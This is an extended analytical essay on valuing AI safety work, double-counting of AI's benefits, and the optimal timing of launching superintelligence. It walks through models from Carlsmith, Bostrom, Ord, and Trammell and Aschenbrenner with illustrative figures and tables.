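Carlsmith thinks the core difficulty is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety. People solve the problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent AI agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. He calls any outcome with both Safety and Benefits a "victory", and Safety without Benefits a "costly non-failure".

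We can attach illustrative values to these outcomes. Let a loss of control be worth 0 and a victory 0.10. A costly non-failure in which people go without AI's benefits for ever is worth 0.03, the same as N. If the default path has a 20% chance of a loss of control, a 30% chance of a costly non-failure and a 50% chance of a victory, A is 0.059. The value of moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another is then:

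| From | To | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Victory | 0.0010 |
| Costly non-failure | Victory | 0.0007 |
| Loss of control | Costly non-failure | 0.0003 |

If we measure safety work only by the disasters it averts, we give it no credit for turning a costly non-failure into a victory. On these figures, that change is more than twice as valuable as turning a loss of control into a costly non-failure. Research that lets people use an AI they would otherwise have had to lock away adds part of AI's upside to the world, and it should get credit for that.

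The size of that credit depends on what would happen without the research. Carlsmith points out that people might get most of the benefits in other ways, such as from AI systems that aren't agents, systems with narrower abilities, or enhanced human minds. If they could get 0.09 that way, solving alignment would add only 0.01 to a future that was already safe. He also doubts whether Safety without Benefits would last, since the threat of losing control would remain. If people held AI back for five years and then released it anyway, unlocking its benefits early would bring them forward by only five years.

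Laws could make deployment depend more on safety research. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting governments block powerful models that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Under such a law, a developer that couldn't control its model would not be allowed to release it, and a researcher who solved the problem would deserve some credit for the model's benefits. But if the developer would have met the requirement a year later without her, she would deserve credit only for the benefits of having the model a year earlier.

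If we are unsure whether AI depends on safety work, we can weight each case by its probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will arrive anyway, with a value of 0.08, and a 10% chance that fear of disaster will keep people from ever building it, with a value of 0.03. A is then 0.075. Work that removed all risk of catastrophe and made AI safe enough for everyone to accept would gain 0.025, rather than the 0.02 it would gain if AI were certain to arrive anyway.

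When AI needs both engineers to build it and researchers to make it safe, adding up the difference each group makes can count the same value twice. Suppose the future is worth 0.10 if both groups do their work and 0.03 if either doesn't. Each group then makes a difference of 0.07, and adding these gives 0.14, but the two groups together add only 0.07. A person choosing between the two jobs should ask which one other people will leave undone. AI companies can pay for engineers, so she can usually assume the engineering will be done and count only what the safety research adds.

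Carlsmith cares most about "transition benefits", his term for the help that safe superintelligent AI could give in handling the arrival of advanced AI. Such AI could make the next generation of systems safe, deal with other urgent dangers, improve governance and help people make wise decisions. He notes that curing cancer isn't a transition benefit. Transition benefits raise S and F, so anyone who has already included them in W shouldn't count them again as a separate advantage of safety work.

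### Benefits that go to the wrong ends

Carlsmith's Benefits condition requires only that some people could use superintelligent AI to do good, whether or not they do. A totalitarian regime that controlled a superintelligent AI and used it mainly for bad ends would still meet the condition. His "victory" can therefore include some terrible futures, which alignment research alone would do nothing to improve. It could even make the AI more obedient to the regime.

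A future rescued from AI takeover may therefore be worth less than 0.10. If half the people who might end up controlling the AI would use it so badly that the future was worth nothing, and the other half would produce an ordinary future worth 0.10, the rescue is worth 0.05 on average. Work that changed who controlled the AI, or how they used it, could recover the other 0.05.

Some of the dangers come from AI's ordinary economic success. Amodei worries that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality, where the main difficulty is sharing wealth rather than producing it. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy or peace as he expects it to favour health, since better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. The same research that makes meat substitutes cheaper could make factory farms more profitable.

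Steering work that moves these benefits to a better use should get credit for the difference in value between the old use and the new one. Suppose an AI company's profits would do 2 units of good as private luxuries and 12 units as medicine for poor countries. A tax that moved the money would add 10 units. If a safety team also made the profits more likely to exist, that gain would depend on both the team and the people behind the tax. It should appear only once in the total, however they divide the credit.

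### When safety work speeds AI up

A technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and a company that worries less about accidents may release its models sooner. Safety work can therefore bring AI forward, and a fair estimate of W has to include the harm this does as well as the good. If a technique cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but faster deployment leaves less time for other precautions and adds 0.6 points, the net gain is 0.0004 instead of 0.001. The benefits would also arrive earlier, but the value of that depends on whose lives we count. If a rival would have released a similar model six months later, the benefits have come at most six months early.

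In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain an advantage by developing AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from their adversaries, but by September 2026 he was calling on companies to slow down. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* reports his belief that an extra "year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He gives no figure, but a reduction from 20% to 15% would be worth 0.005 in the running example, minus whatever the world lost by waiting.

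### When AI shrinks other problems

If AI will cure a disease, other efforts to fight it can do less good. Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year and would take 40 years to end without advanced AI, by which time it would have killed 20 million people. If AI provides a cure in ten years, the disease will kill 5 million people instead. The 15 million lives saved are part of A − N, and they reduce the scale of the disease as a cause.

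The 15 million shouldn't then be added to the scale of AI safety, because drug companies were going to produce the cure anyway. If there were a 10% chance that AI would never arrive without safety work, a tenth of them, or 1.5 million, could be credited to that work.

Preventing extinction shouldn't be credited with the extra lives either. Todd's estimate of 80 million lives saved for each percentage point cut from extinction risk already includes the people the cure would have saved, so adding 1% of 15 million would count them twice.

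The cure is also uncertain. With a 50% chance that AI provides it in ten years and a 50% chance that the disease lasts the full 40, we should expect 12.5 million deaths, which is still well over half the original scale. The possible cure reduces the value only of work whose benefits would come more than ten years from now. Mosquito nets that protect children for the next three years are as useful as before, but a vaccine that would be ready in 25 years loses half its expected value, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will need it by then.

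AI can make other problems larger too. If it gives more people the knowledge to make biological weapons, controls on the materials they would need become more valuable. Deaths from such a weapon could count towards the scale of AI risk or of pandemics, and 80,000 Hours ranks both problems. It makes sense to count the deaths towards both when comparing either cause with something unrelated, such as poverty. But anyone adding the two causes together should count those deaths only once. If controls on materials would prevent most of them, AI safety researchers can take credit only for preventing the deaths that the controls would miss.

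## The cost of delay when all future people count

Taking extra time for safety research can delay AI's benefits. On the impersonal view, the main loss from such a delay is the people who never come to exist because humanity settles space later than it could have, rather than the missed cures.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives a delay prevents. Stars are already radiating energy that could support people, and that energy can't be recovered, so a late start permanently loses part of the future. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people, which makes 10²³ people at any one time. If each person lives for a hundred years, every year of delay prevents about 10²¹ lives, or some 30 trillion a second.

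Bostrom concluded that people who want the greatest total welfare should care much more about safety than speed, because the lives lost to delay, though enormous in number, are a tiny share of all the lives that could follow. Suppose the stars can support civilisation for a billion years, and every year has equal value. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total. An existential catastrophe loses all of it, so one percentage point of risk reduces the expected total by 1%, which is equivalent to losing 10 million years. Bostrom said that cutting the risk by one point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years.

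The same calculation for the running example, with survival (S) at 0.8 and the value of surviving futures (F) at 0.1, gives a slightly longer delay. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.001. The whole future is worth 0.08, so a year's delay loses 0.00000000008, and it takes 12.5 million years of delay to lose 0.001. F doesn't affect this result, because doubling it doubles both the value of a percentage point and the loss from a year's delay. Someone who expects AI to bring a far better future than most people do therefore has no extra reason to hurry.

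Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of humanity's reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that nothing we send out today, even at the speed of light, could ever reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. This limit shrinks by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies cross it annually. If about 20 billion are still within reach, we lose roughly one in 7 billion each year, and it would take 67 million years to lose 1%. This adds only about 15% to the one-billionth we lose each year as stars burn out. Ord cautions that these limits assume the standard model of cosmology. They may not apply if the expansion isn't accelerating.

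Both calculations treat value as linear in resources. If value has an upper limit, losing a few galaxies matters even less. Counting only existing people requires a very different calculation, which Bostrom considers in a 2026 paper.

### If the end moves too

Stars burn at the same rate whatever we do, so in Bostrom's calculation humanity faces a fixed deadline, and each year of delay means a year lost at the end. But our future may not end when the stars burn out. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord asks what would happen if every kind of progress happened a year earlier, and finds that the answer depends on what ends humanity.

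In the earlier example of a million-year future that steadily improves, such a move added 8 units of value if the end date was fixed. It lost 1 unit if humanity's own actions caused its end, because the end also came a year sooner. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

A year's delay does the opposite, losing 8 units in the first case and gaining 1 in the second. So on the impersonal view, it can be unclear whether delay is good or bad. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models usually assume an endless future, where there is always another year to bring forward, and he compares this to a Ponzi scheme whose debts never come due.

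His argument is about moving all progress together, though, and a pause in AI development would hold back one technology while other work continued. Ord calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress". His argument doesn't cover this, because it can change how long humanity lasts. If researchers learn to control AI during a pause, or governments learn to cooperate, humanity is better prepared when AI arrives. But the pause also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that AI could have removed.

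### How long to wait

Background risk is the yearly risk that humanity faces while advanced AI is absent. Natural disasters contribute little to it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that nature has less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. For dangers people create, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, the paper takes a figure of about 0.1% a year from the economist Nicholas Stern. Nobody has measured that risk, but if the figure is even roughly right, a year of waiting loses about a thousandth of the expected value of the future, a million times the loss Bostrom attributes to burning stars.

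Suppose advanced AI, once safely launched, would end all of these dangers by stopping pandemics and preventing wars. The launch carries a one-off transition risk, r, which falls by a proportion k each year as safety research continues. The background risk is h a year. If people launch after t years, the chance that humanity comes through both dangers is

chance of survival = e^(−ht) × (1 − r), where r = (risk at the start) × e^(−kt)

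The first term is the chance of reaching the launch date, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting another year lowers the transition risk by about k × r. It also brings a chance h of a catastrophe that would wipe out the 1 − r chance of success that people already had, so it costs about h × (1 − r). It pays to wait as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They are equal when kr = h(1 − r), which rearranges to

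r = h / (h + k)

For example, suppose transition risk r starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, with a background risk of 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is when r reaches 0.001 / 0.051, or about 2%, which takes about 33 years. Humanity then has a 94.9% chance of survival, compared with 90% if people launch immediately. The table varies h and k, with transition risk always starting at 10%.

| Background risk per year (h) | Yearly fall in transition risk (k) | Transition risk at launch | Years of waiting | Chance of survival |
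|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.0% | 33 | 94.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 23 | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 10 | 90.0% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 78 | 99.0% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 9.1% | 2 | 90.0% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 0 | 90.0% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 5% | 0.002% | 168 | Over 99.9% |

A higher background risk (h) always shortens the wait. The wait is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress (k), because slow progress makes waiting hardly worthwhile and fast progress lowers the risk sooner. From a starting risk of 10%, waiting helps only if k is more than nine times h. Starting at 20% instead would add 14 years to the wait in the first row but wouldn't change the 2% risk at which people should launch.

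The exact launch date matters less than the table suggests. With the figures in the first row, launching after either 20 or 50 years still gives a survival chance of about 94%. It would be a mistake, though, to launch at a 10% risk when a few more years would cut that risk substantially.

The model's weakest assumption is that transition risk falls steadily. Researchers may solve the easy problems quickly and then get stuck, or they may make little progress until they have more powerful systems to study. If the risk fell at 5% a year but could never go below 5%, people should launch after about 14 years, because waiting longer would add background risk without reducing transition risk. The general rule is to compare how much the next year would reduce transition risk with the background risk of that year. Even then, people who launch because progress has stalled could miss a breakthrough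 a decade later.

AI might also leave some of the background risk in place. Suppose it halves the risk, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, and a year of civilisation is worth the same before and after the launch. The acceptable transition risk then falls to about 1%, and the wait lengthens to 46 years. The argument for launching quickly because the world is dangerous therefore depends on AI making the world much safer.

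The decision-maker may also care more about their own country than about humanity. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would put h at 1%. On these figures, it would launch at any risk below 16.7%, even though waiting until the risk fell to 2% would be best for humanity. If the risk were 20%, it would wait nearly four years. If a new safety technique cut the risk to 15%, the government would launch at once.

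### Moving through the danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (the latter of the investment firm Situational Awareness) make a broader case for speed. They assume the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. Humanity's total risk is then the sum of the risks at each level of technology it passes through. If it spends five years at a dangerous level instead of ten, it faces about half the risk there.

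In this simple setting, faster progress either helps or does no harm. If technology never becomes safe enough for the yearly risk to fall towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. If the risk does fall towards zero, faster progress gets humanity to that point sooner. Standing still would be fatal, because even a small constant yearly risk makes catastrophe certain over enough time. If a shock sent the world back to 1924, life might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

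They also give a reason to expect the risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to give up more income for safety. Risk may therefore rise while societies are poor and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the name economists use for things like pollution that get worse and then better as countries grow. In *Securing Posterity*, an essay in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner argues that a society that stops growing halfway would stay at a high level of risk.

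In their model, risk falls fast enough for long-term survival to be possible only if doubling people's income more than halves the value they get from an extra pound. In their main example, doubling income cuts that value by nearly two thirds. Risk today is 0.1% a year and technology grows by 2% a year, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, while spending ten years stuck at today's level would lower it by about 0.6.

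These numbers depend on some strong conditions:

- *All technology speeds up together.* In one of their examples, protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule however fast other technology moves. Speeding up the other technology can then raise total risk without limit and reduce the chance of survival to zero.
- *Governments respond well.* Faster growth helps partly by bringing forward the day when strict regulation is worth its cost. If governments never regulate strictly, much of the benefit disappears, and speed can even do harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technology.
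- *The danger comes from having a technology, not from introducing it.* If each new technology carries its own one-off risk, going faster only brings the same risks forward. If introducing several at once makes each of them more dangerous, going faster adds risk.

The last condition matters most for AI, since people worry mainly about transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument supports speeding up work that reduces the background dangers, but they conclude only that the effect of speeding up AI itself could go either way. Their revised paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the revised paper as adding that the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation makes each new technology riskier. A safest rate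 above zero is a good argument against stopping for ever, but it doesn't show that AI is now moving more slowly than the safest rate.

The philosopher David Thorstad has also criticized the idea of the curve. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model makes consumption the source of risk, when the worst risks probably come from new technology. If so, the model gives little reason to expect those risks to shrink. The 2024 version makes technology the source, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it survives his criticism. They still have to assume that safety spending works well enough to outpace the dangers that technology adds.

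A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a different worry. If the world is fairly safe now but advanced AI would bring a very high peak of risk, speeding up would bring that peak sooner. The commenter adds that society could spend a larger share of its resources on safety without slowing growth, which would lower the peak. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simple model, a higher peak strengthens the case for crossing it quickly. But that holds only if the peak's height is fixed, and rushing is a bad choice if ten extra years of research would halve it.

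### What a delay might do to surviving futures

All these calculations leave F unchanged, but a delay long enough to matter for safety could also affect how good the future is. Countries might use the time to agree on how to divide space, or to decide what protection digital minds should have. Moral progress might continue too. Ord suggests that if advancing all progress turns out to be bad, people might do better to speed up moral and institutional progress and perhaps even delay science and technology.

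Delay could also make the future worse even if humanity survives. A long global ban on advanced AI would need inspectors with access to every large data centre, and whoever ran the inspections might not give up that power afterwards. Careful countries might keep to the ban while a dictatorship secretly developed advanced AI first. Or democracies might weaken during the delay, leaving worse leaders in charge when AI arrived.

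Small changes in F can alter the result. In the running example, a ten-year delay at a background risk of 0.1% a year loses about 1% of the expected value of the future. A rise in F from 0.1 to 0.101 would make up for that. But if enforcing the delay lowered F to 0.09, the delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 11% to break even.

If each year of waiting makes surviving futures 0.1% worse, the effect is the same as another 0.1% of background risk. With the figures in the first row of the table, people should then launch after 19 years, at a risk of 3.8%. If each year instead makes surviving futures 0.1% better, this cancels the background risk, and there is no reason to launch while transition risk is still falling. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer probably depends on how the delay comes about and who enforces it.

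### Scale or a single intervention?

Subtracting the losses from delay from the scale of AI as a cause would be a mistake, because scale belongs to the problem, not to any one way of working on it, and most ways don't delay anything. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception in an AI system may not delay its release at all, and may even speed it up. If we subtracted the losses a pause would cause, we would undervalue her work.

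The cost of delay counts against the interventions that cause it, not against the scale of AI as a cause. W is the value of the path with some extra work, and A is the value of the default path. If the extra work is a pause, W already includes the lost time, the added background risk and any change in F, so subtracting the cost of delay from W − A would count it twice. The cost does reduce the scale for someone who thinks that nobody can prevent a catastrophe without a long delay, because her best reachable path, B, includes that delay.

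Even then, the reduction is tiny if delay only means a later start in space. On 80,000 Hours' rubric, raising the expected value of the future by one part in a billion scores 0 points, and removing a year of 0.1% background risk scores 12. Removing all risk of catastrophe in the running example raises the expected value of the future by a quarter, which scores nearly 17.

A two-year pause would lower expected value by about 0.00016 if background risk is 0.1% a year, and the burning stars and receding galaxies add almost nothing to that loss. If Amodei's "year or two" of extra alignment work cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, it would raise expected value by 0.005, about thirty times the loss. The pause would break even if it cut the risk by only 0.16 percentage points, provided that it doesn't change F and that everyone observes it.

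If only one careful developer pauses, the sum is different. Suppose that a less careful rival has a 10% chance each year of launching first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Adding this to the model changes the best launch point to

r = (h + 0.1 × 0.2) / (h + k + 0.1)

which comes to about 14% with h at 0.1% and k at 5%. A developer whose own system carries a 10% risk should then launch at once, although she ought to wait about 33 years if her rival would wait too. Her reasoning is sound only if she is right that her system is safer than her rival's, and each of them may believe that about their own.

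## The cost of delay for people alive today

On the impersonal view, a year's delay loses about a thousandth of the expected value of the future, nearly all of it through background risk. On a person-affecting view, the loss is the people who die during the delay, about 170,000 a day, if advanced AI could have saved them.

In 2003, Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who already exist, and finds that they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe over a long wait. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics of AI companies often do, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease.

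### A year of deaths

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the roughly 8.25 billion alive. If a safely launched AI would immediately end all deaths, and every death counts the same, then a year's delay does as much harm as adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk that AI kills everyone. The delay is worthwhile only if safety research during that year cuts the risk by at least about that much.

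The exact figure is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the launch anyway. If the risk is 20%, only 80% of them would have survived the launch, so the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to break even.

In the previous section's main example, transition risk started at 10% and fell by 5% of its value each year, and the best wait on the impersonal view was about 33 years. For people alive today, launching at once is better, because the first year of waiting would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, less than the 0.68 needed to break even.

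This comparison depends on how many deaths AI would prevent, how soon, and how much life it would add. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to 31 million additional deaths, and the break-even point would halve. If the cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would still lead to about a year's worth of additional deaths, but they would occur ten years later. The comparison also counts the death of an 85-year-old the same as the death of a child, which makes sense if AI would restore both to youthful health, but much less sense if it would give the 85-year-old three more years.

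### Launching now or never

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If it is never launched, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average.

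Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general rule also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance afterwards, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone who faces the same chance m of dying every year can expect to live 1/m more years. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

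x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk. The top and bottom rows come from Bostrom. The middle row applies his rule to the guess in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150. A typical 30-year-old would then have 120 more years to live.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
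|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 120 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The risk in this rule is extinction. Bostrom adds that people could accept an even higher probability of launching a misaligned AI, since such an AI might not kill everyone.

### Choosing a date

The 97% threshold compares launching now with never launching. It gives nobody a reason to launch at a 90% risk if waiting would lower that risk. Bostrom therefore lets people choose a date. His model is much like the one in the previous section, except that the danger of waiting is that people die of something else first. On his assumptions, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

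risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where k is the yearly rate at which the risk falls. An average of 40 remaining years implies that m₀ is 2.5%. If k is 5%, people should launch at a risk of about 32%, whereas the impersonal calculation with a background risk of 0.1% gave 2%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already remarked that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

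This table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long people should wait when every year of life counts the same.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
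| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are shorter than ten years.

The 1,400-year figure matters less here than it did for the 97% threshold. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait would shrink only from eight months to five if people could live for ever after the launch. Assuming shorter lives after the launch has a much larger effect. The wait would be a little over four years if people had 120 years left, and almost eleven if they had 60.

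### How fast people actually die

The 2.5% yearly death rate is a more serious weakness. At that rate, over 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the actual number, which is about 170,000 a day. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading everyone's deaths evenly over the years, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than his model implies.

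The launch rule depends on the death rate in the year of the decision. At the actual rate of 0.75%, if the risk falls by 10% a year, launch should wait until it reaches 6%, instead of Bostrom's 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, that means waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

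The correction matters less for people who want a better life soon. Suppose that life after the launch is twice as good and that people value each year 3% less than the one before. If we start again from 20%, an immediate launch is best with Bostrom's death rate, while a wait of about two and a half years is best with the real one.

### Impatience and diminishing returns

Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, which he models with a 3% yearly discount. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth 18. If the choice is between now and never, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%.

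He also considers diminishing returns, because ten more years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. He uses a standard curve from economics with a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of health studies. On this curve, without discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

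The next table shows the best wait under each assumption. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above it and adds one more.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts the same | 8.1 months | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
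| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing returns (0.26) | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the optimal wait for AI if AI only extends life, because the added years are far off and count for less. If AI also makes life much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life soon.

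Under all of these assumptions, people still launch when the risk is high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they launch when it reaches 20.6%. If it falls by 1% a year, they launch at 47.9%.

Someone with a curvature of 0.26 is quite willing to gamble with her life. If a gamble would either double her remaining years or kill her, she would refuse it at even odds but accept it at a 60% chance of winning. Bostrom says that few people would accept even odds, and many would presumably want much better odds than 60%. Someone who insisted on 90% would have a curvature of about 0.85, and her highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never, without discounting, would be 42% instead of 97%.

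### A short pause at the end

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once researchers have the real system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios the system already exists, and its risk falls during a pause at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% after four months, 10.5% after 1.3 years and 8% after 6.3 years. With discounting and diminishing returns, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

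Bostrom then asks what people should do if they could also control how soon the system arrives. Suppose the system would arrive in ten years by default, and that the risk is 20% now and falls by 5% a year until then. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years early.

This advice depends on researchers learning much faster once they have the system, and Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea. It also requires people to pause once they have built the system. A company that rushed to build it and then skipped the pause would launch with a 20% risk, having given up the ten years of safety work that would have cut the risk to about 12%.

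The best length for a pause also depends on how the first powerful systems affect death rates. If they made the world more dangerous and doubled the yearly death rate, the 1.3-year pause for a 20% risk would shrink to 6.6 months. If new medicines instead cut death rates to the level that Bostrom expects after a launch, the pause for a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

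Nobody will know the exact risk, so Bostrom also models safety tests. The AI system is equally likely to have any of seven starting risks between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. People launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In the scenario where the system already exists, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The gains are small because the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so they are little help in deciding whether 20% is too high.

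### Who gains from haste

People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, because they may die before a later one or have less to lose if an early one goes wrong.

Under the launch rule, people's interests differ widely depending on their chance of dying. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and every year of life counts the same. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, should want to launch at any risk below 32%. A healthy 20-year-old in the same country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after the launch. As long as her death rate stays that low and the risk keeps falling, she gains nothing from an earlier launch.

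Bostrom adds that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should want an earlier date, since the worst off tend to have the least time left. Some people think a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. On that view, an early date would risk the lives of the young for little benefit to the old, so the best date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people who hold it are blaming age for the effects of illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of their last year in exchange for excellent health.

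People of different ages would want the AI transition to happen at different times even if they agreed about the facts. Averaging over the whole population hides this conflict, which matters for whether anyone is entitled to choose the date for everybody else.

### Killing some to save the rest

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of extinction could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch would kill. One reader of the paper used this to imagine a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. For anyone who cares only about average life expectancy, this deal is as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone lives that long.

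Almost everybody would find it monstrous to kill 97% of people for certain. The reader argued that a 97% risk of extinction is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants and nobody could after extinction. The same argument applies to the lower risks in Bostrom's later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people in his basic model launch when it reaches 32%, and the expected deaths are the same as from killing about a third of the world.

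Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only that life expectancy would rise if people took a 97% risk, not that the risk is acceptable. He thinks that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are equally good. He also pointed out that killing some people and saving others would leave them with very unequal lives, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

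These replies weaken the comparison, but they also limit what anyone can conclude from the model. If causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, that also applies to the launch. A company that launches a system with a 32% risk of killing everyone may cause those deaths, while a government that delays it fails to prevent deaths from disease. Anyone who rejects the killing because of this difference should also give more weight to deaths from a launch than to deaths from waiting.

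### Children and the future of humanity

Most people want their children to outlive them, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks that concern for family and friends roughly cancels out as a reason to change the date of the AI transition. A grandmother may accept a later date for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers.

Bostrom considers only people who already exist. He told critics that he wouldn't defend this person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view that combines several moral theories, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments act more as though only current citizens mattered than as though all possible future people mattered equally.

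People may care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction, and even a little concern changes the result a great deal. In the example where people launch when the risk is 32%, they wait about nine years and can expect about 774 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of everyone who might live later, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be about 16%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that is best for them, so they can halve the risk to future generations while giving up fairly little themselves.

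### Is life extension so close, and only through AI?

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch brings very long lives to everyone at once. He acknowledges that new treatments usually need long trials and then time to spread, but he applies this only to systems that come before superintelligence. If superintelligence needed ten years to develop and deliver the treatments, many of the oldest people would die before receiving them even if the launch weren't delayed, so they would have much less reason to want an early launch.

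Other readers objected that Bostrom never estimates the chance of long lives without superintelligence. Narrower AI systems or ordinary research might find ways to slow ageing. Bostrom calculates what would happen if death rates fell before the launch, but his main results assume they won't. He replied that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but progress so far has been slow.

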